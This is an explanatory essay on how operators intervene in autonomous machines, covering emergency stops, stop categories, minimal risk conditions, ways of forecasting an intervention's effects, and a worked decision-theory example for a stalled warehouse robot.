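
An operator who changes a goal leaves the means to the system, while one who revises a plan chooses some or all of them. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019), an essay on the open problems of engineering autonomous systems, illustrates both with a driverless delivery vehicle in a factory yard. If workers have loaded the wrong package, they need to call the vehicle back, which replaces its goal of delivering the package. If emergency work blocks the usual route, someone may need to tell the vehicle to "use the handicap ramp behind building C", which sets part of the route but keeps the destination.

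The worker who recalls the package needs to know that it is the wrong one, and ideally what else is on board. The worker who suggests the ramp takes on part of the planner's job and needs to know that the vehicle fits on the ramp, can climb it with its current load, and can get from the top to its destination. If any of these is false, the vehicle may get stuck somewhere worse than where it started.

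Dorais and colleagues describe how the crew of a Mars base could share this work with planning software. Each morning, the crew review what the automated systems did overnight and any new objectives from Earth. If, for example, the previous day's soil results were interesting enough to justify more samples, the crew state the new objective and their preferences, and the software constructs a modified plan. They can inspect the plan partway through, change goals or constraints, compare alternatives and choose one. The software handles the dependencies between steps so that the crew do not have to keep them all in mind, but the crew still have to judge whether the objectives are right.

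The distinction matters when an operator tries to correct a goal by editing the plan. Suppose the second patch of seabed no longer needs to be mapped, and the operator deletes the waypoints there but not the goal of mapping it. The next time the software replans, it may put the waypoints back. The vehicle will seem to the operator to have ignored the command, although it is correctly pursuing its unchanged goal.

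### Temporary interventions and lasting changes

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), the computer scientist Thomas Herrmann uses "intervention" more narrowly, to mean an exceptional change that lasts for a limited time or applies to a single case, after which the system returns to its regular behaviour. This excludes both emergency stops and lasting reconfigurations.

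Herrmann uses a truck's brake assistant, which is meant to prevent serious rear-end collisions, to explain how an intervention differs from an emergency stop. The assistant may brake against the driver's wishes when a car joining the motorway cuts in close ahead. Some drivers therefore switch it off and occasionally forget to switch it back on, leaving the truck without this protection. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it switches itself back on and signals that it has done so.

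An emergency stop ends the process altogether, and restarting can be slow and expensive. Herrmann points out that people therefore avoid using it, either letting a process run when they should interrupt it or finding unofficial ways around the emergency stop. A temporary intervention avoids the restart because the system remains active in the background and can resume at once.

If the assistant resumes automatically while cars are still merging, the driver gets the unwanted braking after all, perhaps when they no longer expect it. Herrmann requires the interface to make clear when an intervention begins and ends, and wants organisations to check whether the interval is too long or too short. With the button, the driver doesn't have to remember to switch the assistant back on, but does have to know how long the interval lasts, which is a smaller burden.

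A reconfiguration lasts longer than an intervention. Herrmann's example is an office coffee machine with a knob that adds water. Turning the knob is an intervention if it affects only one cup, and a reconfiguration if it changes every later cup, which other users will notice. Frequent interventions of the same kind suggest that a reconfiguration is needed. If truck drivers press the button at every motorway entrance, the manufacturer could use map data to suppress the assistant there and sound a clear warning in the cab. Finding such patterns requires a record of interventions and the reasons for them.

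Herrmann sorts temporary interventions into six levels. Each level has one form for systems that control something continuously, such as a car or a heating system, and another for systems that decide one case at a time, such as software that orders goods for a warehouse.

| Level | What the user does | Example in continuous control | Example in case-by-case decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the process or rejects a decision for now | Halting automatic parking while a group of children passes | Delaying one order until a storm is over |
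| 2 | Takes detailed control or modifies a decision | Driving by hand past a construction site | Entering special requirements that an emergency has created |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the present situation | Lowering the speed through attractive scenery | Adding a rule that removes certain goods from priority handling |
| 4 | Makes such a change to explore its effects | Raising an alarm threshold to see if false alarms stop | Having a route planner avoid one road to see if rush-hour deliveries speed up |
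| 5 | Makes a change that takes effect in future | Reducing the garden watering for several days | Holding back a type of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Influences several connected processes, allowing for side effects | Delaying several power-hungry appliances until the sun returns | Suspending an order until a court rules, although other deliveries depend on it |

The levels are in order of mental effort, which for Herrmann depends mainly on how much the person has to plan. A person can move up the levels while dealing with a single problem. Suppose a factory's maintenance software warns that a pump is about to fail because its pressure is fluctuating. The plant operator may ignore the warning, which is level 1, or raise the threshold for acceptable fluctuation, which is level 3. A careful operator could then move to level 4 by looking up past failures that the software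 predicted correctly and checking whether it would still have predicted them with the higher threshold. This operator does more work than the one who ignored the warning, but is much less likely to disable a useful alarm.

Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and monitor their actions, and did not test them on users. Tests would be difficult at present. Herrmann knows of no interface that offers the whole range, only individual controls that allow temporary changes, such as the "party" setting on a heating system. The problems that call for intervention are also rare and hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

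Mental effort is a poor guide to how much the operator needs to know or how bad a mistake would be. Suspending the truck's brake assistant is at level 1 because it takes a single simple decision, but while the assistant is suspended, only the driver can prevent a collision. Reducing the garden watering is at level 5, though the worst likely result is some dead plants. Taking over a car at speed is at level 2 because a practised driver steers largely by routine, yet the driver needs a current and detailed picture of the traffic. The taxonomy also has no separate level for changing a goal or revising a plan. It is most useful for reminding designers of the many options between switching a system off and leaving it alone.

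### How little a person can know and still intervene well

Herrmann argues that people can intervene only if they can tell whether an intervention is possible and useful, where to apply it and what effect it will have. This is a strong version of the claim that awareness is a precondition for intervention, and the emergency stop is the obvious counterexample to it.

A person can make a sound decision to stop a machine while knowing very little about it. A cleaner who sees a factory robot catch a technician's sleeve can hit the red button and stop the arm without knowing the robot's task, its program, its next movement, or whether the fault lies with the robot or the technician. Knowing these things would not improve the decision. Machinery standards deliberately make this kind of intervention possible. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) specifies that a single human action must trigger an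 emergency stop, which must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions. In the factory yard that Harel and colleagues describe, a worker drops a contact lens in front of the delivery vehicle, which cannot see it. The worker knows almost nothing about the vehicle, but does know that the lens is in front of it.

The cleaner can manage with so little because engineers had to establish, before the robot went into service, what cutting its power would do from any position it might be in. The model of intervention implications is built into the machine's design, as a button that is safe to press, so the cleaner does not need to carry it in their head. The cleaner also does not have to be sure that there is a danger, because losing some production time to a needless stop is much less serious than an injury.

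OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, tells its inspectors to check that employers give awareness training even to people such as cleaners and warehouse staff, who may pass the barriers around a robot without working on it. The requirements are much stricter when someone takes manual control to teach the robot a task. OSHA's manual calls for a trained operator who knows the program and the connected equipment, and it limits the robot to under 10 inches (250 mm) a second. The US robot standard also requires the handheld control to have a three-position switch. The robot moves only while the operator holds the switch in the middle position, so it stops if the operator lets go or clenches in panic.

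Restarting a machine after an emergency stop takes more knowledge than stopping it. The cleaner could stop the robot without knowing exactly where the technician's arm was, but whoever restarts it should know. The Machinery Regulation of the European Union (2026), which applies from January 2027, says that releasing the emergency button may permit a restart but must not cause one. In general, the operator at the controls must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone before starting the machine, unless the control system prevents it from starting while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and leave people time to get clear.

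The strong claim is false as a general rule because what a person must know depends on the intervention. A well-designed emergency stop can require very little knowledge.

### When stopping is dangerous

The counterexample depends on the machine being safe once it has stopped. An aircraft that loses all power in flight can at best glide. If a car stops in a live motorway lane, other drivers may hit it at full speed. Harel and colleagues mention a passenger who urgently asks to get out of a driverless car where there is no safe place to stop. The request is clear, but carrying it out immediately could kill the passenger.

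Industrial machines present the same difficulty on a smaller scale, so engineers distinguish three ways of stopping. The definitions in the European standard EN 60204-1, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* reproduces, depend on what happens to the power:

- A category 0 stop cuts the power to the moving parts immediately, and they come to rest without control.
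- A category 1 stop keeps the power on to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts it.
- A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt, but leaves the power on afterwards.

Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives the same three categories for NFPA 79, an American standard. The best choice depends on the machine. With a category 0 stop, a heavy spinning drum may keep turning for some time, whereas a category 1 stop can use the motor to slow it. A category 2 stop suits a short pause in which a motor must keep holding up a load. The EU regulation has a similar provision, the "operational stop", which requires the machine to monitor and maintain its stopped condition because the power is still on.

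An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, according to the summary of an older edition of the ISO standard in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*. Both end with the power off, so a software error cannot set the machine moving again. But some machines are not safe without power. The EU regulation does not require an emergency stop device on machines where it would not reduce the risk, for example because it would prevent the special measures needed to deal with the danger.

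Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that a walking humanoid robot balances by continually moving, so cutting its power with a category 0 stop makes it fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. A category 1 stop would help if the robot could crouch or sit down before losing power, but that takes time and needs working balance control, which may be what has failed. ISO's *Robotics*, a safety standard for industrial robots that balance actively, was still a committee draft in June 2026.

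Spacecraft can face the opposite danger, where stopping protects the machine but ruins the mission. Dorais and colleagues describe a simulated arrival at Saturn, where the spacecraft must fire its engine to slow down and enter orbit. The engine overheats, and the onboard software immediately shuts it down. The spacecraft is about to fly past the planet and is too far from Earth to wait for instructions. The software has already prepared a backup engine, so it makes a new plan and fires that engine once the spacecraft has cooled. The shutdown was right because there was a backup and enough time to use it. A person with a stop button who knew only that the engine was too hot could not have known whether stopping it would ruin the mission.

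For road vehicles, engineers replace the simple stop with a "minimal risk condition". SAE International, an engineering body, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the fault and the road, the vehicle might stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, or drive back to its depot. At level 3 of SAE's widely used scale of driving automation, a human has to be ready to take over and bring the car to this condition if necessary. At levels 4 and 5, the automated system must be able to do it alone. An aircraft has no stopped condition until it lands, so the nearest equivalent is a routine that gets it to the ground safely. Many drones fly back to their launch point when they lose their radio link.

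The EU regulation includes a comparable idea for autonomous mobile machinery. A remote supervisor may use the supervisory function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to "a safe position and a safe state", not to change its route or goal. The regulation thus deals with the supervisor's limited knowledge partly by limiting what the supervisor can do. Even the permitted actions are allowed only when the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices work. Read literally, the rule would block a remote stop as well as a remote start if the camera failed. The machine must in any case ensure its own essential safety functions, and it must not operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

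A minimal risk condition lets the operator press one button without working out the safest way to stop, as the cleaner did. But the system then has to choose a manoeuvre from its own record of the surroundings, which can be wrong. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later told regulators that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, to which it normally responded by pulling out of traffic. The car should have stayed where it was. A remote operator with a "pull over" button would have needed to know that she was under the car.

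## Predicting what an intervention will do

The Cruise car's manoeuvre would have been sensible after an ordinary side impact. To predict what a command will do, an operator therefore needs to know the current state of the particular system as well as the command's usual effects.

A little notation makes this exact. At any moment the system is in a state s, which includes its surroundings, its own condition and the software's record of both. It has goals g and constraints c, and from these its planner P produces a plan:

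π = P(s, g, c).

An intervention i alters s, g, c or the plan itself. Cutting a rope off the survey vehicle alters s, and so does correcting its position estimate. Dropping the second patch of seabed alters g, lifting the ban on the shipping lane alters c, and deleting a waypoint alters π. If Y(i) is the predicted outcome with the intervention and Y(0) the predicted outcome without it, the implication of i is

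Δ(i) = Y(i) − Y(0).

The minus sign is used loosely. An outcome is a list of things such as arrival times, battery levels, finished tasks and damage, and Δ(i) lists the differences between the two outcomes. Both predictions have to cover the same period. They should also assume the same chance events. If a storm may come, the operator should compare intervening in a storm with not intervening in a storm.

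### A forbidden corridor

Suppose a hospital robot leaves the pharmacy at 13:50 with medicine for a ward. It is booked at a charging dock for 14:00 and starts a linen round at 14:30. The dock holds a booking for five minutes, then gives the place to another robot until 14:30. The operator sees on a camera that a cleaner is mopping the corridor to the ward, and marks the corridor as forbidden to keep the robot out of the way. The robot replans through the main lobby, where a crowd of visitors slows it to half its normal speed.

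| | No intervention: the robot waits two minutes for the cleaner | Corridor forbidden, as the planner predicts | Corridor forbidden, as it turns out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the ward | 13:56 | 13:56 | 14:02 |
| Reaches the dock | 14:01 | 14:03 | 14:15 |
| Starts charging | 14:01 | 14:03 | 14:30 |
| Starts the linen round | 14:30 | 14:30 | 15:00 |

The implication of the ban is the difference between the last column and the first. It has five parts, and an operator can get any of them wrong.

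The direct effect of a command is what it changes before the system reacts to it. Here the command adds one entry to c. An operator can mispredict even this simple change. If the map divides the corridor into two segments, the operator may have closed only one of them.

The system's own response, here the new route through the lobby, depends on when the system learns of the change. *Discovering Agents* (2022) and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguish interventions made before an agent chooses its policy, meaning its rule for deciding what to do, from interventions made afterwards. The agent can adapt its policy only to the earlier kind. Marking the map at 13:50 lets the planner choose the lobby from the start. If a porter instead shuts a fire door halfway down the corridor and nobody enters the change in the software, the robot sets off on a plan made for an open corridor,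 meets the door, and has to come back before taking the detour through the lobby.

Side effects fall on tasks and people the operator did not have in mind. The medicine is only six minutes late, so an operator who watches just the delivery will think the ban went well, but the linen round is half an hour late. If the ban applies to every robot in the building, it also sends the other robots into the lobby, which makes the crowding worse.

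Reversibility is about what the operator can still undo, and until when. In the formal setting of *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024), every intervention that fixes a variable has an inverse that unfixes it. The corridor ban is reversible in this sense because one click removes it, but the click does not bring back lost time. At 13:51 the operator can lift the ban and lose about two minutes. By 14:02, when the robot reaches the ward, lifting the ban can no longer save the booking, because the robot would reach the dock only at 14:07 even with the corridor open.

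Finally, the robot can resume normal operation only when the floor is dry, someone has lifted the ban, and the robot is charged. A ban with no expiry time may outlast the operator's shift, in which case the robot will keep using the lobby for days. Some planners make a new plan only when the current one fails, so a robot with such a planner would finish its trip through the lobby even after the corridor reopened.

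The planner's forecast correctly predicts the response but misses the side effects, because its map uses the travel time for an empty lobby. An operator who relied on it would have expected the ban to cause a two-minute delay. The operator could have used other forecasting methods, which make different errors.

### Running the software forward

The most direct method is to try the intervention on a copy of the system:

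1. Load the current state into a simulator, along with a copy of the system's software.
2. Run it forward without the intervention and record what happens.
3. Return to the same starting state, apply the intervention and run it again.
4. Compare the two records, then repeat both runs under other conditions that might hold, such as a fuller lobby.

Because the copy runs the real software, it replans as the real system would. The operator doesn't need to know how the planner works, and the method is usable even when nobody knows. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) apply the method to a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles. They treat the network as a black box, learning about it only by removing obstacles and rerunning the scene.

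In the paper's example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash with everything else gone, but removing only obstacle 3 from the original scene doesn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing 1 and 3 together does change the outcome. An operator who has found something that contributed to a failure therefore still has to test whether an intervention prevents it. It is also worth looking at the whole run, because the definition that Yaacov and colleagues use counts a failure as avoided if the car no longer fails *in the same way*, even if it crashes into a different obstacle. Twenty obstacles have more than a million possible combinations, so the paper includes an approximate method to reduce computing time.

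That analysis takes place after a crash. For a system that is still running, the simulator needs the current state, which can be hard to get from a distance. Porathe (2021), in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, considers an operator on shore who looks after several unmanned ships and suddenly loses contact with one, so that its camera and radar pictures go blank. The ship's software then has to act without the operator, perhaps by holding course in mid-ocean, or by leaving the traffic lane and stopping in the English Channel.

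Porathe proposes keeping an exact copy of the ship's decision software in the control centre and feeding it the same data as the original, so that it should make the same decisions. When the link drops, the copy continues from the last data it received, and the operator watches a simulated ship do what the real one is probably doing. The control centre might still pick up position reports relayed by other vessels and coastal radio. Without fresh data from the ship, the simulation is soon out of date, and Porathe recommends it only for short gaps in the connection.

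Porathe's copy is meant to keep the operator informed, but a control centre could also run a second copy with a command added and compare the two before sending the command. Another of Porathe's sketches partly offers this comparison. When the ship meets another vessel, the display shows the software's chosen course as a solid green line, other courses that obey the collision rules as dashed green lines, and courses that break the rules as yellow and red lines. The operator overrides the software by clicking on a line. In an alarm, the screen also counts down to the decision deadline and shows what the ship will do if the operator does not answer. This is Y(0), which operators usually have to guess with ordinary displays. All of this is desk research, and Porathe had not yet shown it to any users.

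Forward simulation needs a copy of the software, the current state, and a model of the surroundings that runs faster than real time. Whoever updates the software on the ship has to update the copy as well. The most awkward failure is a wrong starting state. A copy that receives a frozen position estimate will make the same bad decisions as the ship, so agreement between the two is not evidence that the estimate is correct. The simulation can also be incomplete. A hospital simulator without visitors would predict that the robot reaches the dock by 14:03, just as the planner did.

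Software that learns or behaves randomly also makes prediction harder. If the ship's controller adjusts itself as it sails, the copy has to learn from exactly the same data, or it gradually becomes a different controller. If the controller picks actions at random, one run shows only one possible outcome. An accident with a 1% chance of happening in each run has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 runs. Yaacov and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that only the environment varies from run to run.

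### Asking the planner for a different plan

A planner already models what each action requires and changes, so an operator can use it to forecast the effects of an intervention without simulating the whole system. The method grew out of attempts to explain plans to people who disagree with them, who tend to ask contrastive questions of the form "why did you do this and not that?" Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, proposed answering with a second plan. The software follows the original plan up to the point of disagreement, inserts the action the person would have chosen, and has the planner work out the rest.

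When a person forces an action into a plan, the planner may undo it. If the software forbids that, the new plan may still return to the old one after a few steps, and comparing the two plans then shows how much worse the detour makes the new one. The planner may also find a plan for a different goal, or no plan at all. An operator who forces an action on a running system should be ready for the same reactions.

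In their worked example, two planetary rovers must analyse a rock, take a picture and analyse some soil. The planner's schedule takes 53 time units and uses Rover 0 for the rock. Someone asks why the planner did not use Rover 1. When Rover 0's sampling action is removed, the new schedule takes 63 units and gives every job to Rover 1, which has to throw away the rock sample to make room for the soil. This is quite informative as a forecast of what would happen if an operator forbade Rover 0 to take the sample. It shows that the mission would finish ten units later and Rover 0 would sit idle.

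An alternative plan does not explain why the rover is idle in the original. When Fox and colleagues required the plan to include Rover 0, the planner had it drive to the rock and do nothing there. When they required Rover 0 to achieve a goal without sampling the rock, the planner found no plan. Rover 0 was idle because it cannot reach the soil and only Rover 1 carries a camera that can take the picture. These facts are in the problem description, but a person has to infer the reason from a series of failed alternatives.

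Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, turned the idea into a general procedure. They first showed plans to 15 people and collected 168 questions, about 90% of which were contrastive and concerned particular decisions. The most common type, with 75 examples, was why an action was in the plan. Their software translates each type of question into a constraint, adds it to the planner's model, and runs the planner again. It then checks the new plan against the original model and shows the two plans side by side.

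To forbid an action, the translation adds a fact, "not yet done", that is true at the start and becomes false if the action is taken. The goal now requires this fact to be true at the end, so no plan that contains the action can reach the goal. To force an action into the plan, the translation adds a "done" fact to the goal that only this action can make true. The planner needs no modification, so the planner used to predict an intervention's effect can be the same one that will respond to the command.

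In their running example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry move two pallets between six shelves. Tom prepares the shelves while Jerry carries both pallets, and the job takes 20.0 time units. After preparing the last shelf, Tom drives on to the next one and does nothing there. An operator might well see this move as a waste and forbid it. The new plan takes 23.5 units. Only one robot can occupy a shelf at a time, so without the move Tom blocks Jerry from delivering the second pallet and has to go back and fetch it himself.

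Another question about the same plan is why Tom doesn't pick up the second pallet when he passes it early on, instead of preparing that shelf. To answer, the software works out the exact state at that moment, including the fact that Jerry is halfway between two shelves, and plans from there. An operator of a running system needs to plan from the current state because the real robots cannot start the day again. The planner finds no solution, because both robots would be carrying pallets and no shelf would be ready. A robot cannot prepare a shelf while carrying a pallet, or unload onto an unprepared shelf, so this reasonable-looking command would have left both robots stuck.

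The method needs a planner with an explicit model, and an operator who describes the task in the same terms as the planner. Its main drawback is the extra planning time. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions for 12 planning problems, including crew schedules on the International Space Station. For every problem, the median extra planning time was under four seconds, though one question added almost two minutes. The planner found no plan within the time limit (usually three minutes) for 86 of the 840 questions, 30 of which removed an action. A plan may still exist when the planner fails to find one, and an operator who doesn't realize this may give up a good intervention.

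Sometimes the extra constraint produced a better plan. In one case it cut about 85 units from a plan of 256. A constraint can only rule plans out, so the better plan was already available and the planner had missed it. Krarup and colleagues count this as an advantage, since people can discover improvements by asking questions. But it also makes an intervention's effect harder to predict, because the difference between two plans combines the effect of the constraint with the planner's luck in searching, and the operator sees only the total.

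Brandão, Canal and colleagues, in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, show the same dependence in software that plans a robot's movements. A simulated robot reaching for a shelf took one route after ten seconds of planning. When asked why the robot had not gone to the left of a table, the software searched again with a budget of 30 seconds and found that route. Another of their planners failed from one starting guess and succeeded from a different one. If the operator's forecast comes from a longer search than the real robot has time for, the robot may not do what was forecast.

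Krarup and colleagues also tested their software on 20 volunteers, who questioned the warehouse plan until they were satisfied. Ten saw the old and new plans with the differences highlighted in colour and the costs marked, and the other ten saw them without this help. The first group asked more questions, 5.1 on average against 3.7, and gave the explanations a median rating of 4 out of 5, against 3. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because both groups had the replanning, so the comparison tests only the highlighting and marked costs. The p-value of about one in ten million also seems to come from counting each person's several ratings as if they were independent. The researchers did not check whether the volunteers could predict what the robots would do. Several volunteers asked for the reasons behind the planner's choices, which a second plan does not supply.

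The most serious weakness of contrastive replanning is that both plans come from the same model. The software checks the new plan against the planner's original model, so if that model shows the lobby as empty at two in the afternoon, the check will pass, even though the operator may know that the lobby is busy then. Research on model reconciliation addresses differences between a person's model and a planner's, but contrastive replanning does not change the planner's model.

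### Setting a variable and cutting its causes

The hospital could try to correct the planner's estimate from past trips. Suppose the log contains 200 trips through the lobby, which took six minutes on average, but all of them happened at six in the morning, when cleaners usually mop the corridor and the lobby is empty. Six minutes is the correct average for trips when the robot happened to go that way, but it is the wrong estimate of how long the trip will take if the operator *makes* the robot go that way at 13:50.

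The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard mathematics for this distinction. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (1994) uses the example of a barometer. Someone who sees the reading fall learns that a storm may be approaching, but someone who forces the needle down to the same reading learns nothing about the weather. Ordinary probability has one expression for both cases, P(storm | reading). Pearl adds a second, P(storm | do(reading)), for when someone sets the reading.

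To calculate it, an analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Each variable has a mechanism that determines it from its direct causes, apart from some random disturbance. Without interventions, the probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of one term for each variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xⱼ | direct causes of xⱼ).

An analyst represents an intervention on one variable by deleting the arrows into it, removing its term from the product, and fixing its value. Every other mechanism stays the same, so only variables downstream of it can change. In the hospital, time of day affects both the crowd and, through the cleaners' habits, the robot's route. Forcing the route removes the effect of time of day on the route but doesn't change the crowd at 13:50, so the forecast uses the speed of a robot in that crowd.

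Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto (2026), in *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, built such a model for a robot that works among people. In their diagram, time and place determine how crowded a spot is, crowds and unexpected obstacles slow the robot down, and speed affects how fast the battery drains. Obstacles affect the battery as well as the speed, so past trips give a misleading picture of what a given speed costs. If S is speed, L is battery loss and O is whether there was an obstacle, the estimate from observation is

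P(L | S) = Σ P(L | S, O) P(O | S),

whereas the estimate for a speed that someone sets is

P(L | do(S)) = Σ P(L | S, O) P(O).

Each sum runs over the cases with and without an obstacle. The only change is the last term, which weights the cases by how common obstacles are in general instead of how common they were on trips at that speed. Suppose a slow trip uses 2% of the battery on a clear path and 6% with an obstacle. Obstacles occur on 30% of all trips but on 90% of slow ones, since they are usually why the robot was slow. Slow trips in the log therefore used 5.6% on average. If the operator orders a slow trip, the expected use is only 3.2%. An operator working from the log might reject a slow trip that the battery could easily power.

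Castri and colleagues feed these predictions into the robot's route planner, which adds up distance, expected crowding and expected battery loss for each stretch. A planner like this would have had a reasonable chance of predicting the missed charge. In simulated conferences and airports, with 200 trials per method in each setting, the robot completed more tasks with this planner than with a shortest-path planner or one that allowed for people's personal space. The team also ran the planner on a real robot at a poster session and a social event. The robot made its forecast only once, at the start of each journey, so the forecast would have missed a crowd that gathered later.

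Causal models also help prevent a subtler mistake. When an operator does one of the system's jobs by hand, people can misread the result as evidence of what the system was trying to do. In *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, Goldman, Geib and Miller describe a case where software watches a person and sometimes helps. The person does action a, which belongs to two possible plans, p and q, each with probability 0.67 (the person may be pursuing both). Action b belongs only to p. If the person does b, then p is certain and q drops to 0.33. If the software does b for the person, both stay at 0.67, because the software's action isn't evidence of the person's aims. But b makes another action, c, possible, and c now has a 0.5 probability of coming next.

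When an engineer opens a valve by hand, the open valve is no evidence that the control software was about to open it. The engineer still has to expect the software to go ahead with any step that was waiting for the valve to open.

A causal forecast needs the right diagram and enough data to estimate the numbers on its arrows. Once these are in place, forecasting takes little computation. Castri and colleagues learned their diagram from one hour of simulated data for each of two settings. For the simulated airport, they kept the diagram and re-estimated the numbers from two minutes of observation, which works as long as the arrows stay the same. They say they would need to learn the diagram again to account for a physical factor missing from the model, such as battery temperature, or a change in behaviour, such as people deliberately blocking the robot.

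A hidden common cause is the most harmful source of error in a forecast, because the forecast still looks precise. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios* (2026) describes work by Cannizzaro and Kunze on planners that ignore such causes. These planners calculate biased values for their options, so they choose worse actions.

Pearl's assumption that an intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the rest unchanged also may not hold for autonomous systems. A planner with information about the intervention may change how it makes all its later decisions. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* adds a variable to the diagram for each agent's decision rule, so that an intervention can alter the rule as well as the action. The analyst then has to know how the agent chooses its rules, which is a reasonable requirement for a well-documented planner but often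 not for a neural network.

### Controllers that learned their behaviour

Some robots run on a neural network that has learned by imitating people to turn camera images directly into movements. Such a controller may have no written constraints to edit and no readable plan to compare with another. An operator can still run a copy forward, but the copy needs the images the camera would capture after each movement. Several projects from 2026 get this information from a world model, a second network trained to predict what will happen next from the current view and the robot's next movements.

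*Foresight* (2026) applies a world model to long handling tasks. The controller proposes its next few movements, the world model predicts their result in a compressed form, and a detector turns the prediction into a failure score. An alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold that varies during the task. Because the detector reads the world model and not the controller, it may also work with other controllers. *FARM* (2026) leaves an existing world model unchanged and trains only a small detector to read failure signals from it. It also describes ContactGuard, a system that predicts harmful contact before the robot moves.

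Other methods don't need a separate world model. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm when both the camera images are unfamiliar to the controller and its proposed movements are highly uncertain. It needs no examples of failure, which are expensive to collect on real machines. *JEPA Policy* (2026) uses a controller trained to predict a compressed version of the future, and compares the prediction with what the camera then sees. This adds almost no computation, but the mismatch appears only after the robot has moved.

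These alarms forecast Y(0), the outcome if the operator does not intervene. They can warn that the robot is about to drop a cup, but they do not predict whether pausing the robot, taking over or moving the cup would help. Pausing the robot while its arm is stretched out might make it drop the cup.

A world model that takes movements as input could go further, because the operator's movements can replace the controller's. It would have to predict the results of clumsy or unusual actions as reliably as those of good ones, which would be difficult for a model trained only on successful grasps. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) addresses this with simulated failures. Its training data vary the gripper's position, orientation and closing time, and include missed contacts and failed grasps as well as successes. The model predicts video from a starting image and a sequence of movements.

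That covers the direct effect of the operator's movement, but not the controller's response to it. To predict the response, the operator's software would have to give the predicted image to the controller, use the world model to predict the image that follows the controller's next movement, and repeat these steps. A small error in an early image, such as a cup two centimetres from where it would really be, can lead the controller to choose different movements, making every later prediction wrong. Many of these controllers also choose partly at random, so the software has to repeat the whole sequence several times to find out how widely the results vary. If someone retrains the controller, earlier forecasts of its responses no longer apply.

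## Deciding whether to act now or find out more

A forecast for each intervention does not settle which one to choose, because the operator is rarely certain what is wrong. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, offers a rule. The operator lists the possible diagnoses and gives each a probability. For each intervention, the operator estimates the cost under each diagnosis, including lost time, damage and staff. The best choice is the intervention with the lowest expected cost. If p(h) is the probability of diagnosis h, the expected cost of intervention i is

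E(i) = Σ p(h) cost(i, h).

The operator can often ask the system another question first. The value of the question is the amount by which it lowers the expected cost of the best choice:

V = min E(i) − Σ P(a) min E(i | a).

Here a ranges over the possible answers, and E(i | a) is the expected cost once answer a has changed the probabilities. The question is worth asking if V exceeds the cost of the delay.

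### A stalled robot

Suppose a warehouse robot has stopped in an aisle because its sensor shows an obstacle ahead. There is a 70% chance that the sensor is faulty and a 30% chance that something really is in the way. The operator has three options:

- Abort the job and send someone to fetch the robot. This costs $50 whatever the cause.
- Recalibrate the sensor. This costs $10 if the sensor is faulty. If the path is blocked, the robot learns to ignore a real obstacle and drives into it, which costs $200.
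- Reroute the robot. This costs $10 if the path is blocked. If the sensor is faulty, the robot stalls again somewhere harder to reach, which costs $100.

| | Sensor fault (0.7) | Blocked path (0.3) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Recalibrate | 10 | 200 | 67 |
| Reroute | 100 | 10 | 73 |

Aborting is the best choice, even though it isn't the ideal remedy for either fault. The sensor is probably to blame, but an operator who recalibrated it for that reason alone would pay $17 more on average than one who aborted.

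Now suppose the operator can run a diagnostic query that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever fault is present. It will point to the sensor 66% of the time. The probability of a sensor fault then rises to about 95%, and recalibrating has an expected cost of $18.60. The other 34% of the time, the query points to a blocked path. The probability of a blockage then rises to 79%, and rerouting has an expected cost of $28.50. The expected cost averages $22 over both answers, which is $28 less than acting without the query. If the delay costs $5 a minute, the operator should run the query if the answer takes less than about five and a half minutes.

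A less accurate query is worth much less. At 70% accuracy it is worth about $6, because the operator would still abort after the answer "blocked path". Below about 62%, it is worth nothing, because the operator would abort whatever the answer.

An operator who is unsure of the cause should abort here, because aborting costs the same whatever the fault is. It is the best choice when the probability of a sensor fault is between 44% and 79%. The finer interventions cost much less if they fit the fault and much more if they don't, so they are worthwhile only when the operator is fairly sure of the cause. If aborting cost $500, it would be too expensive, and the operator would have to recalibrate without knowing the cause. The query would then be worth $45 instead of $28.

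The result depends on estimates that may be wrong. For example, the query may be far less than 90% accurate if its answer comes from the same faulty sensor. A low average cost can also include a small chance of disaster. Even after the answer "sensor fault", recalibrating has a 4.5% chance of causing a collision. If people work in the aisle, the operator may refuse that risk whatever the average cost.

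### How sure is sure enough

The example also shows that how sure you need to be before acting depends on how bad a mistake would be, so "act once you are 90% sure" is a poor rule. Recalibrating is better than aborting once a sensor fault is 79% likely, while rerouting is better than aborting once a blockage is 56% likely.

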